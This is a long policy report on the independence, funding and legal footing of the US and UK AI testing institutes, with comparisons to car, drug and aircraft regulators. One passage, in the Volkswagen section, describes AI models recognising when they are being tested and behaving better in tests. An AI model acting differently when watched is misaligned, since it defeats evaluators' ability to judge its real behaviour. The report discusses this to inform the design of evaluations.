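AISI is part of a ministry and has no legal independence to stop ministers from changing its work. When the government renamed AISI in 2025, it also announced that the institute wouldn't focus on bias or freedom of speech. The government openly steered AISI's remit in this case, but still left it a broad research programme.

AISI's leaders are also well connected. In September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ became its interim director. Jade Leung advised the prime minister on AI while she was AISI's chief technology officer, so she could explain a test result to him without waiting for it to pass through several departments. According to Transformer, such links give AISI more influence across government than CAISI has.

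Her second job, advising the prime minister, also created a risk that she would find it harder to publish something that embarrassed him. If she held something back, outsiders would probably never find out.

AISI's publications are reassuring, though. It named the American models that performed best at hacking, and reported its own agents' actions against real people in July 2026. Officials who controlled AISI's publications mainly to protect the government would have had a strong reason to bury that incident. So a background in intelligence and closeness to the prime minister aren't enough on their own to silence a testing team.

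AISI's openness may depend partly on Britain having few leading AI developers, so the comparison is a little unfair to the Americans. AISI mostly tests models made by foreign companies, so a bad result rarely hurts a British firm. An American official who publishes a bad result may hurt one of the country's most valuable companies. British ministers want those companies to invest in Britain, but they have less at stake than American officials do.

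Joint testing with Britain's AISI also gives CAISI some protection, because the US government can't hide results as easily if both institutes hold them. But Britain would risk losing access to later models if it published the results without American agreement.

### Would contractors have fared better?

A government has similar powers over an outside evaluator that it pays.

| Power | Used on a public team | Used on a contractor |
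|---|---|---|
| Appointments | Dismiss the director or leave the post empty | Pick another firm or reject named staff |
| Publication | Order the team to stop | Require approval in the contract |
| Remit | Rewrite the team's duties | Pay only for certain tests |
| Reporting line | Move senior staff | Change which official receives the work |
| Use of results | Ignore them | Ignore them |

A contractor can be even easier to silence. The approval clause would be in the contract from the start, so officials wouldn't need to issue an order that someone might leak. US federal contracts also normally let the government cancel for its own convenience if it pays for finished work and some closing costs. A White House that removed Burns over his past employer could just as easily refuse to hire a firm full of former Anthropic researchers.

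Contractors have some protection from political pressure. The White House can't dismiss a private evaluator's director. A firm that loses a federal contract can use money from donors or other clients to keep its team together, and it can still publish work the government didn't pay for. METR published its report on GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, less than three weeks after the Journal revealed the halt at CAISI. METR needed OpenAI's cooperation but wasn't subject to the White House's instruction to CAISI.

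METR's other funding protected it, and a contract wouldn't have. Grants protect evaluators better than contracts do, though officials can still refuse to renew a grant.

### Which protections would work?

The protection with the most support in Congress is a law that makes CAISI permanent. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, has called for one. The AI Security and Innovation Act would put CAISI's current duties into law and commission a study of moving it out of NIST. Listing the duties in law would stop an administration from quietly changing them. It wouldn't have protected Burns or prevented the publishing halt unless the law also addressed those problems directly.

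Some members of Congress have discussed moving CAISI to another department, since the Commerce Department's main purpose is economic growth, which can conflict with safety. Moving it might weaken the pressure to promote American companies, but CAISI would still answer to the president, because the secretaries of energy, war and state work for the president too.

A fixed term would make firing a director more awkward, but American presidents have ignored fixed terms before. FBI directors serve ten-year terms, and Trump dismissed James Comey in 2017, less than four years into his. Congress could allow dismissal only for misconduct or neglect, though courts have grown sceptical of such limits on presidents. A fixed term also doesn't address vacancies. A rule putting a career scientist in charge until the post is filled would help more, and would have kept CAISI under someone with no other agency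 to run.

A director's protection wouldn't cover the rest of the team. An official who decides whether new staff stay after their trial year has power over the people who write the reports. Leaving that decision to career managers at NIST would be safer.

A duty to publish would have made the biggest difference in 2026. It could require CAISI to list every model it tests, with the test date and the risks covered, and to release a short summary of the results within, say, 60 days of the model's release. Secret details could go in a classified annex, the format the five senators requested for the answers to their letter. Even if officials made the summaries vague, the list would show which tests had no proper public result.

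Developers give CAISI access voluntarily, so a company that expected a bad report might refuse to hand over its next model. Letting companies request redactions, on terms like those OpenAI and Apollo agreed on, would reassure some of them. Compulsory access would solve the problem more completely.

A duty to publish also needs someone who can enforce it. In September the White House's cyber office reached an agreement with the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, which had sued under the Freedom of Information Act for documents on the voluntary testing framework. The office later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. A lawsuit and an agreement didn't get those documents released, so a vaguely worded duty to publish test results probably wouldn't work either. The law should set a deadline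 and specify who can sue if CAISI misses it.

Reports to the legislature can include results the public shouldn't see. CAISI's director could send full results, including classified ones, directly to the relevant committees without White House approval. Congress didn't start asking why the public reports had stopped until August, two months after the press revealed that they had. Regular reports to the committees would have shown members what CAISI was finding in the meantime.

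This protection works only if legislators want to use it, and members of the president's party are often reluctant to embarrass him. Budd's letter shows that some will object, but a letter can't compel an answer. Congress may press harder from January 2027, because Democrats won both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Their committees will be able to subpoena officials and documents, and incoming chairs have already promised to investigate AI companies and the White House's ties to industry. They could start by asking for a list of every American model that CAISI has tested since June.

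## Does testing capacity survive a change of government?

The new Congress can question CAISI's leaders from January 2027, and a new president could change or close CAISI from January 2029. A government can also keep a testing institute's name while losing its ability to test. That ability depends on staff, money, legal authority, access agreements with developers, test materials such as questions and practice networks, and developers' trust. Trust matters most where no law requires companies to hand over their models.

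A government can restore funding in the next budget, but staff who have left for METR or Anthropic may not return. Test materials are simple to store, but AISI's hacking tests became too easy within months, so a stored set soon becomes much less useful.

### The American handover of 2025

In January 2025 President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI and told officials to review everything agencies had done under it. This didn't automatically close the US AI Safety Institute, because the Commerce Department had announced the institute separately, two days after Biden signed the order. But two months after the revocation, Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) described the institute as existing only "on a temporary basis".

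The clearest loss was legal authority. Biden's order had used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct parts of industry, to make developers share some test results with the government. Brookings notes that many people had criticised this use of the act. After the order was revoked, the government had only voluntary agreements.

The institute also lost its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, who left in February. That month, press reports said NIST might dismiss about 500 employees who were still in their trial period. NIST dismissed about 70 in early March, and it's unclear how many worked on AI testing. A new team is especially vulnerable to this kind of cut because so many of its staff are recent hires.

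Congress gave the institute $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Inflation made that worth a little less each year, but the change of president didn't cause a cut.

The 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic also survived, with changes. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported in May 2026 that the government had renegotiated both to match its AI Action Plan and directions from the commerce secretary. The new terms don't seem to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies now give CAISI more access or less.

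Google, Microsoft and xAI also signed agreements that month. These are only weak evidence that developers still trusted CAISI's testers, because companies also have reason to please an administration that can restrict their exports, as it did with Anthropic's a few weeks later.

The June 2025 renaming changed the institute's stated purpose more than its staff's work. The institute kept testing models, including DeepSeek's. According to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*, Representative Jay Obernolte said the institute had "many of the same functions" under both administrations.

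A testing team that survives a change of government can still be disrupted if the new government later changes its mind. CAISI's worst disruptions, including the loss of two directors and the halt to publishing, came in 2026, more than a year after the handover and with the same president still in office.

### Three British prime ministers

The UK has changed prime minister twice since Rishi Sunak, a Conservative, founded AISI in 2023. Labour won the general election of July 2024, and Keir Starmer's government soon shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects the Conservatives had announced, but AISI kept working. Its department advertised a second contract for chemistry and biology tests within six weeks of the election, and in November AISI and its US counterpart published a joint test of Anthropic's Claude. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair under Sunak, stayed on.

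AISI's remit narrowed when it was renamed in February 2025. Sunak had wanted it to study everything from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks (McKeon, 2025, *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech*). Labour dropped bias and added a team on criminal misuse, shared with the Home Office. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said AISI's work "won't change" (DSIT, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*). That was an exaggeration, but AISI did continue to test models for hacking and weapons risks.

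AISI also got more secure funding. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, says the government gave it £240 million in 2025 and puts its annual budget at about £66 million. That is roughly $89 million, which fits the estimate implied by Transformer's ratio. At that rate, £240 million would last more than three and a half years. AISI can therefore plan hiring and contracts further ahead than CAISI, which depends on a new appropriation every year. A later British government could still revisit the funding.

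Andy Burnham, also from Labour, replaced Starmer on 20 July 2026. He abolished DSIT, AISI's parent department, and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet* reports that he removed the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, but promoted her junior minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan.

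Hogarth warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random. The Institute for Government, a think tank, estimates that each new department costs at least £15 million upfront and far more in lost productivity. In *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, Ball (2026) quotes a consultant who expected to get nothing done with the government until September or October.

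The reorganisation probably didn't cause AISI's hacking accident, which began five days after Burnham took office but stemmed partly from a much older decision. Jade Leung stayed on as vice-chair, and the October Budget promised AISI more money.

Burnham also relied on the institute in public. He asked it to publish a letter briefing him on the growing risks and offered its expertise to other countries, according to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*. The move to the centre of government has probably made AISI more influential, but it also gives a future prime minister who dislikes its work more direct control over it.

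The interruption to AISI's access that autumn came from Washington, not from the change of prime minister. In October, Narayan said AISI was again testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). He added that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". A British law or a generous budget would not fix this, because most leading developers are American companies and answer to the American government first.

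| What must survive | US, from January 2025 | UK, from July 2024 | UK, from July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Director and others left | Chair stayed | Chair stayed; loss of testers unknown |
| Money | $10 million a year, unchanged | Kept, then a multi-year settlement | Another £120 million promised |
| Legal authority | Compulsory reporting ended | No power to demand models | No power to demand models |
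| Access agreements | Renegotiated, then extended to more companies | Pre-release testing continued | Interrupted by Washington, then restored |
| Test materials | No known loss | No known loss | No known loss |
| Developers' trust | Hard to judge; more companies signed | Companies kept cooperating | Most companies kept cooperating |

Britain's AISI faced an easier test because all three prime ministers supported it. Trump had campaigned on repealing Biden's order, so CAISI's survival is stronger evidence that a technical team can outlast the government that created it, but it is only one case. No incoming government in either country has tried to abolish its institute.

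### What a statute would add

Neither institute seems to have been established by statute. British prime ministers can create, merge and abolish departments largely without Parliament's approval, which is how Burnham could move AISI so quickly. In late 2024 Kyle proposed legislation to make AISI a separate public body, but Parliament hasn't passed such a law. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the US institute "lacks a formal authorization from Congress". The EU's AI Office is more secure, since its power to evaluate models comes from the AI Act and doesn't depend on who runs the Commission.

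Obernolte argued in January 2026 that it was "unhealthy for us to have every successive administration spin up a brand-new agency". Michael Kratsios, the president's science director, agreed that Congress should write CAISI into law. In June the House Science Committee unanimously approved Obernolte's bill to do so, the AI Security and Innovation Act.

The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the version that went to the committee, gives the institute's duties the most protection. It lists testing American and foreign models among those duties, and tells the director to set up a process for voluntary agreements with developers. The director could send assessments straight to the National Security Council and would take part in White House discussions of AI policy. But the centre could not make or enforce rules, so developers could still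 refuse access.

The bill would also help with hiring by letting the commerce secretary pay up to 15 technical experts as much as the vice president's official salary, about $290,000. That is well above CAISI's current ceiling and within METR's advertised range. Fifteen people could be a large part of CAISI's technical staff. Obernolte proposed removing the limit of 15, then withdrew the proposal, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

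To keep developers' trust, the bill would require the centre to get a company's consent before publishing information the company provided. No government could use the information to regulate the activity it relates to, and the public couldn't get it through freedom of information requests. Companies would probably share more on those terms, but the public might learn less. The director may publish an evaluation but doesn't have to, and a developer might argue that results from a model it supplied count as its own information.

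The director would also have no fixed term or protection from dismissal. The bill creates a new "Center for AI Security and Innovation" without explicitly transferring CAISI's staff, tests or agreements to it. The Commerce Department could presumably rename the existing team again, but the bill doesn't require that.

The law would also expire five years after it takes effect. If Trump signed it in early 2027, it would cover the handover of January 2029 but expire in early 2032, before the one in 2033. Congress could renew it, but the institute's supporters would have to persuade lawmakers again.

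### The $20 million ceiling

The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate appropriations law.

Transformer attributes the $20 million figure to a House rule that stops bills from authorising more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. Obernolte called that amount "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, the amount in his broader draft, the Great American AI Act. He withdrew that amendment as well, saying it wasn't yet possible to know exactly how much CAISI needed.

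Twenty million dollars is twice CAISI's 2026 appropriation, but less than the administration requested for fiscal 2027 and less than IFP estimates even a limited version of the institute would cost. Passing this version of the bill would make CAISI more permanent without making it much bigger.

### What the midterms changed

Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November, according to Lau and colleagues. They would still need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that overcome a filibuster, and they're far from the two-thirds in each chamber needed to override a veto. Codifying CAISI should be easier than most AI legislation, because it already has support from both parties and from Kratsios.

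The likely new committee chairs are also sympathetic. Zoe Lofgren, who is expected to lead House Science, said in June that she would have supported the $100 million amendment. In February, Maria Cantwell, who is in line to lead the Senate Commerce Committee, joined with another Democrat and two Republicans to introduce her own bill to write CAISI into law, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. A version of it passed the same committee in 2024 but never became law.

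If the House bill doesn't pass by early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats may then want more than a permanent version of the current institute. Cantwell has called for enforceable safety standards and independent audits before release, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. Adding those to the bill would give CAISI's results more effect, but the bill could then lose Republican votes and the president's signature. A modest bill attached to the annual defence or spending legislation probably has a better chance of passing.

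Committees can act sooner by holding hearings. *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), a forecast by the law firm WilmerHale, predicts that they will ask how CAISI's renamings have changed its mission and how staff changes have affected its capacity and independence. The answers could show how much of the institute has survived since 2025, which its budget and list of agreements don't reveal.

### A law without a budget

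The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) shows how little a statute alone can do to protect an agency. Congress created the OTA by law in 1972 to get independent advice on science and technology. Its governing board had six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties. The office produced about 750 studies.

Republicans won both chambers in 1994 and promised to shrink Congress's own budget. They stopped funding the OTA the following year, and it closed in September 1995. It had about 140 permanent staff and cost roughly $22 million a year, close to what Obernolte's bill would authorise for CAISI.

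Congress never repealed the law that created the OTA, so the office kept its legal authority after it closed. Its reports are still available, but its staff left for other jobs. In 2019, House appropriators approved $6 million to revive the office, but the final budget did not include the money. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, expanded its own technology team that year, 24 years after the OTA closed.

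The OTA is an imperfect comparison for CAISI because it advised Congress and did no testing. CAISI might also be harder to close because companies and security agencies want its work. Still, the law that established the OTA hasn't kept it funded for the past 31 years, and CAISI received $10 million in each of three years without a law of its own.

Even if Congress funds testing, the administration might not spend the money. FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’* (2026) reports that the administration appears to be withholding research money that Congress approved. Lofgren wants future laws to be "more prescriptive on how money is spent". For CAISI, a law could set an amount for testing and a deadline for spending it, but Congress would still need a way to make the administration comply.

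### Would outside evaluators last longer?

Outside evaluators that rely on federal money are at least as vulnerable as CAISI. In March 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the administration was cancelling 83% of USAID's programmes. The cancellations ended thousands of awards to companies and charities. Science agencies also ended grants, particularly for work on climate or diversity. AI testing wasn't a main target, but these cuts show how quickly a new administration can end outside work it dislikes.

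Federal contracts normally include a "termination for convenience" clause, which lets the government end the contract by written notice even if the contractor has done nothing wrong. The government pays for finished work, the cost of work under way and reasonable closing costs, but not the profit the firm expected on the rest. Courts rarely overturn a termination unless the contractor can prove bad faith or a clear abuse of discretion.

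Suppose a government hires a firm for 24 tests at $300,000 each and cancels after ten. The firm receives $3 million for the finished tests, plus its costs on any others it has started. It loses up to $4.2 million in expected income and has to find other work for its testers or let them go. The next administration could sign a new contract, but the testers might have taken other jobs by then.

Grants can be even less secure. Federal rules let many agencies end a grant that no longer serves their priorities, which change with the administration. A recipient can sue, but in 2025 the Supreme Court indicated that many claims over cancelled grants belong in a court that mainly awards money, and money awarded two years later wouldn't bring back a testing team that had already disbanded.

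Evaluators with private funding avoid these risks but often depend on a few donors. METR raised millions through the Audacious Project alone. Coefficient Giving, a foundation funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, has supported Redwood Research, FAR.AI and SecureBio. It is also the main funder of Transformer, which has reported on CAISI's problems.

Donor funding can end faster than a government programme. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founders had become major funders of AI safety work, collapsed within days in November 2022. Some groups never received money they had been promised. The Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a testing team, decided to return a $1.25 million grant because it thought the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors.

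A public team and an outside evaluator protect testing capacity best when different events would threaten them. For illustration, if each had a 20% chance of collapsing during a presidential term and the risks were unrelated, the chance of both collapsing would be 4%. But if the evaluator got most of its income from the government that ran the public team, one hostile administration could end both, and the chance of losing both would be closer to 20%.

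The two teams would also need separate access to models. METR could keep its staff and money through a change of president and still lose access if developers became less willing to work with it. A government could store copies of its unclassified tests with an outside evaluator and pay that evaluator to run some of them every year. If the public team closed, the evaluator would still have working tests and know how to use them.

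## How do vehicle, drug and aviation regulators use outside testers?

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety agency, writes detailed test procedures and pays contractors, including crash-test laboratories, to carry them out. An outside evaluator that ran a government's AI tests every year would be in much the same position as those laboratories. Regulators of car emissions, drugs and aircraft divide the work differently.

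| Product | Who writes the test | Who runs it | Who pays | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car safety | NHTSA | Maker before sale, contracted laboratories afterwards | Maker, then NHTSA | NHTSA engineers |
| Car emissions | Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Maker, with EPA's laboratory repeating some tests | Maker, and EPA for the repeats | EPA |
| Drugs | Company, under government rules | Doctors, hospitals and contract research firms | Company | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) |
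| Aircraft design | Maker proposes, Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agrees | Mostly the maker | Maker | FAA staff, and maker's employees acting for the FAA |

### Crash tests under contract

American carmakers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA doesn't approve a model before it goes on sale. According to NHTSA's *OVSC Mission*, which describes its compliance office, the agency selects some models each year, buys them from ordinary dealers and sends them to independent laboratories for testing. Buying from dealers prevents the maker from supplying a specially prepared car.

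NHTSA decides what to test and what the results mean, but contractors carry out all its compliance tests. The Associated Press recently left out these contractors when it contrasted AI testing with car safety, describing NHTSA as running cars into walls itself. NHTSA's *Compliance Test Laboratories* lists 16 contractors. Even in this old market, some tests have few providers, and only one laboratory on the list offers the test for brake hoses.

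The test for fuel leaks after a rear-end crash shows how much an agency can settle in advance. NHTSA's *Laboratory Test Procedure for FMVSS 301R* (2007) sets out these steps:

1. The laboratory drains the fuel and fills the tank to 92–94% of its usable capacity with a purple cleaning solvent, so that leaks are easy to see.
2. It puts a dummy in each front seat and adds ballast until the car is between 5 and 10 kg below a target weight.
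3. A 1,361 kg trolley with a crushable face hits the back of the parked car, off-centre, at 79.3 km/h, give or take 0.8.
4. Technicians weigh what leaks out. The car fails if it loses more than 28 grams before it stops moving, more than 142 grams in the next five minutes, or more than 28 grams in any single minute of the 25 minutes after that.
5. If the car passes, a machine rolls it through a full circle, holding it for five minutes after each quarter turn, with similar limits on leaks.

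The procedure leaves the laboratory little room for judgement, so a different competent laboratory should get a similar result. Two devices measure the trolley's speed just before impact, each to within 0.08 km/h. The laboratory must also submit its step-by-step method and equipment list, and it can't start until NHTSA approves them in writing. When a company called Calspan ran this test on a 2010 Honda Insight for NHTSA, the trolley weighed 1,357 kg and was travelling at 78.6 km/h, both just inside the permitted range.

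The test has also changed slowly. In 2003, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Fuel Systems Integrity* replaced an older crash test at 48 km/h with the present one at about 80 km/h. The agency issued its instructions to laboratories in 2005 and revised them twice in the next two years, once to clarify how clean the solvent must be and once to correct the trolley's weight. AISI's hacking tests, by comparison, needed much bigger changes within months.

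NHTSA's testing contractors have good reasons to be careful. NHTSA's *Laboratory Test Procedure for 49 CFR Part 537* (2023), which covers measurements for fuel-economy rules, requires the laboratory to have preliminary data ready within 30 minutes of finishing. If the laboratory departs from the procedure, the test is invalid whatever the result, and NHTSA can order another within two weeks, on a car that the contractor has to supply. The contractor is independent of the carmaker but can't release its findings without permission.

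When a car fails a test at a contractor's laboratory, NHTSA officials decide whether the maker broke the law. The maker can first examine the car, check the calibration of the instruments and question the laboratory's staff. NHTSA's engineers then analyse the data, and the agency may press for a recall or start legal action.

This system covers only a small share of cars. NHTSA's *Office of Vehicle Safety Compliance Quarterly Metrics* shows 118 vehicle tests in the year to March 2025, plus 373 tests of equipment such as tyres and helmets. One car may undergo several tests, so the number of models tested is probably lower. NHTSA relies on the threat of a random test to make carmakers do their own testing properly.

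A fixed test also finds only the faults its designers thought to look for. General Motors sold millions of cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of position while the car was moving, cutting power to the airbags. The company began recalling them in 2014, and its compensation fund accepted 124 claims for deaths. A standard crash test wouldn't normally reveal the fault, because the switch had to slip before the crash. NHTSA had received complaints and crash reports but didn't open a formal investigation, and its own review in 2015 found that staff hadn't understood the airbags well enough.

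Some test procedures also don't fit new designs. The fuel-leak procedure specifies where to set the steering wheel, but a driverless car may not have one. NHTSA (2020) confirmed that makers can certify vehicles even if the agency's written tests can't be run on them. NHTSA needs its own specialists to adapt the tests, but Reinhart's *As Recalls Slow & Rulemaking Stalls*, from a law firm, reports that the agency cut 4% of its staff in February 2025, including people who worked on the safety of automated vehicles.

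### The government laboratory that missed Volkswagen's software

The EPA must certify a car's emissions before the maker can sell it. The maker runs the tests and submits the results, and the EPA repeats some of them at its own laboratory in Ann Arbor, Michigan. It has typically retested about 15% of vehicle groups, choosing two-thirds of those at random. Before 2015 it also tested a few dozen cars a year that were already in use. Volkswagen still deceived the agency for about six years, despite these checks and the EPA's in-house experts.

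Volkswagen's diesel cars carried software that detected emissions tests. The standard test takes place on rollers and follows a published pattern of speeds, so the software could identify it from signs such as the steering wheel's position and how long the engine had been running. It turned the full emissions controls on only during the test. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, in normal driving.

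The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, requested the tests that exposed Volkswagen's emissions fraud. It wanted to show European legislators that diesel cars could be clean, using cars sold in the United States, where the limits were stricter. Thiruvengadam (2019), a member of the West Virginia University team that did the tests, dates the request to November 2012. Between March and May 2013 the team, which wasn't looking for fraud, tested three cars in a laboratory and then on the road with portable equipment. The two Volkswagens passed in the laboratory, but their emissions on the road were many times the limit. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within it.

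The team submitted its report in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and began a voluntary recall that December. California's air regulator tested the repaired cars and found that they still polluted too much. The regulator and the EPA then said they wouldn't approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesels without a proper explanation. On 3 September 2015, the company's engineers admitted to using the software. The EPA issued a formal notice of violation two weeks later.

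A university group found the problem and published a puzzling measurement, but had no way to make Volkswagen explain it. Regulators got a confession because they had the power to block the company's sales.

The EPA's main change was to make its tests less predictable. A week after the notice, Cook (2015), in *EPA Expands Emissions Testing Procedures Amid VW Scandal*, quoted Chris Grundler, who ran the agency's transport office, as saying "we are upping our game". In new guidance, the EPA warned carmakers that it might test any car under conditions drivers could reasonably meet in normal use, and Grundler said the agency wouldn't reveal the extra tests. Federal rules also require a carmaker to convince the EPA that a suspicious design doesn't unnecessarily weaken emissions controls outside the official test.

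Contracting out the laboratory work would probably have made no difference, because the fault was in the published test protocol, and a contractor following it would have got the same clean result. In-house testing does not protect against a product that can detect when it is being tested.

AI models can sometimes tell when they are being tested. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 occasionally told testers that it thought they were testing it. Unlike Volkswagen's software, which engineers deliberately wrote to cheat emissions tests, a model may learn to behave better in tests without anyone at the developer intending it. Evaluators therefore need an equivalent of the road test for emissions, such as realistic tasks that don't look like an exam, or records of how the model behaves in ordinary use, most of which developers hold.

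### Drug trials and the laboratory that faked its data

Drug companies design and pay for their own trials, under rules the FDA sets and enforces. They often hire contract research firms to run a trial or analyse the samples. The FDA reviews the data when the company applies to sell the drug, and it sends inspectors to some of the sites that produced them. The FDA's *Notifications on Data Integrity* says that the company remains responsible for the data, even when it hires another firm to produce them.

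Drug companies also pay for much of the FDA's review. RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates* lists a fee of $4,600,753 for an application that needs clinical data, and base revenue of about $1.5 billion for the fee programme. CAISI's 2026 appropriation would cover little more than two such fees. Companies can't choose their FDA reviewers, which limits their influence. But they have some say in how fast the agency works, because Congress must renew the fees every five years and the FDA negotiates review deadlines with the industry beforehand.

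The arrangement can fail, as it did at Cetero Research, whose Houston laboratory measured how much of a drug was in patients' blood. Generic drug makers used these measurements to show bioequivalence, meaning that the copy acts in the body like the original. The usual test requires the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two drugs' average blood levels to lie between 80% and 125%.

Cetero paid its chemists by the number of runs they completed in a day, and some doubled or tripled their income by adding runs. If a run's control samples gave wrong readings, the chemist had to stop and repeat it, which cost the chemist money. Some chemists instead substituted good control readings from other runs. Fierce Biotech's *FDA Notifies Pharmaceutical Companies that Studies Conducted by Cetero Research May Require* reproduces the FDA's finding that false dates and times were widespread in the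 records and that staff had apparently manipulated samples to meet the acceptance criteria.

FDA inspectors had visited Cetero's laboratory many times over a decade without discovering the fraud. Scientific American's *FDA Lets Drugs Approved on Fraudulent Research Stay on the Market*, an investigation by ProPublica, reports that the records looked unusually clean and often had gaps, which Cetero filled when inspectors asked. The lead inspector, Patrick Stone, later said he should have wondered why something was always missing.

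Cashton Briscoe, an employee who operated one of the measuring machines, exposed it. He complained to the company in April 2009 and called the FDA that June, but then stopped cooperating. He had photographs of swapped control samples and information about a hidden filing system for failed runs. Cetero Research (2011) said that it had found the false times itself and reported them voluntarily. ProPublica's dates cast some doubt on that account, since Cetero contacted the FDA only after Briscoe had called.

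When inspectors returned in May 2010, employees brought them eight carts of files covering about 1,400 trials. FDA (2010) recorded that the laboratory hadn't noted when it processed samples in some validation runs. According to Stone, the laboratory's president admitted that it had been caught.

About 100 drugs, including 81 generics, had been approved based partly on Cetero's tests. The FDA couldn't tell from its own records which applications depended on the suspect studies, so it had to ask the companies. It announced the problem in July 2011 and ordered new work in stages. The FDA's *Notification to Pharmaceutical Companies* required companies to repeat or reanalyse the oldest studies. For studies from March 2008 to August 2009, they could instead hire an outside auditor to check all of Cetero's part of the work, using a plan written by the FDA. The auditor had to be independent of both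 Cetero and the drug company, and the FDA had to receive the full report whatever the auditor found.

By the spring of 2013, the FDA had finished reviewing new evidence for only 21 drugs. It hadn't named the affected drugs or withdrawn any, while its European counterpart had withdrawn seven. The FDA said it had found no harm to patients and no discrepancy between a generic and its original. Most of Cetero's results may therefore have been right, but the agency was slow to check them.

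The FDA has since become better at spotting made-up data. *Data Integrity and Data Quality Issues in Abbreviated New Drug Applications* (Ren, 2026), a presentation by an FDA official, describes a study with two groups of volunteers. The generic's peak blood level was 2.86 times the original's in the first group and 0.32 times in the second. Reviewers suspected somebody had swapped samples. They used software to look for pairs of volunteers with almost identical results, and compared the laboratory's other studies with studies of the same drugs done elsewhere. Inspectors then found a notebook in which the laboratory had listed matching pairs.

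The FDA rejected all of that laboratory's studies and made the companies repeat them at other firms. It also stopped rating some generics already on sale as equivalent to the originals. A contract research firm that loses the FDA's trust may lose all its clients. That threat hasn't stopped the problem, since Ren lists six firms that the agency named between 2011 and 2025.

Surprise visits help too. An unannounced inspection at Semler Research in India turned up a suspicious spreadsheet, though the company said someone had planted it, according to RAPS's *A Rogue CRO Employee, a Suspect Spreadsheet*. The FDA's capacity for such visits has varied. Citeline's *US FDA's Bioresearch Monitoring Program Should Evaluate Hiring And Retention Strategies* reports that the number of research inspections fell after 2017, and Hogan Lovells' *FDA BIMO inspection trends* puts it at about 650 in fiscal 2021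 and more than 1,000 in 2024. Citeline also reports that inspectors resented colleagues at headquarters for softening their recommendations.

A government that hires AI evaluators could repeat Cetero's mistake by paying for each completed run. It could also copy the FDA's remedy by requiring every contractor to hand over full transcripts, which government scientists could search for copied outputs, missing failures and results that don't fit those of other evaluators. Records with no failed runs or broken tools should make a reader suspicious, as Cetero's Houston records should have.

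### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The FAA must approve an aircraft's design before airlines can fly it, but it has never had enough staff to check every part. It has long let qualified people outside the agency make some findings on its behalf. Since 2009, a unit of Boeing employees has done this work for the FAA under an Organization Designation Authorization. Boeing pays them, and they report to Boeing managers. Before that, the FAA appointed individual Boeing engineers, who dealt directly with FAA specialists.

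The 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with software called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down if a sensor showed the nose was too high. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings repeatedly set off MCAS, and the pilots lost control. The two crashes killed 346 people.

During development, Boeing increased how far each activation of MCAS could move part of the tail, from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. In October 2019, an international panel of aviation authorities reported that Boeing hadn't updated the certification documents to reflect the changes. The FAA's specialists didn't know enough about MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it independently. The panel found that the FAA's Boeing office had about 45 people to oversee a company unit of about 1,500, and that some of the office's engineers had little experience.

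The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA at first delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and by late 2016 had delegated 79 of 91. Boeing had presented MCAS as a small change to an existing system, so the FAA had little reason to keep that part for itself. An agency can't make a good decision about which checks to delegate if the company controls what the agency knows about the risks.

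The House Transportation Committee's September 2020 report examined the role of Boeing employees who had authority delegated by the FAA. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Several of the employees with delegated authority knew about this, but the committee found no sign that any of them told the FAA. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of such employees who responded said they had felt undue pressure. The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own experts on other safety questions after Boeing objected, so a bigger technical staff wouldn't have solved every problem.

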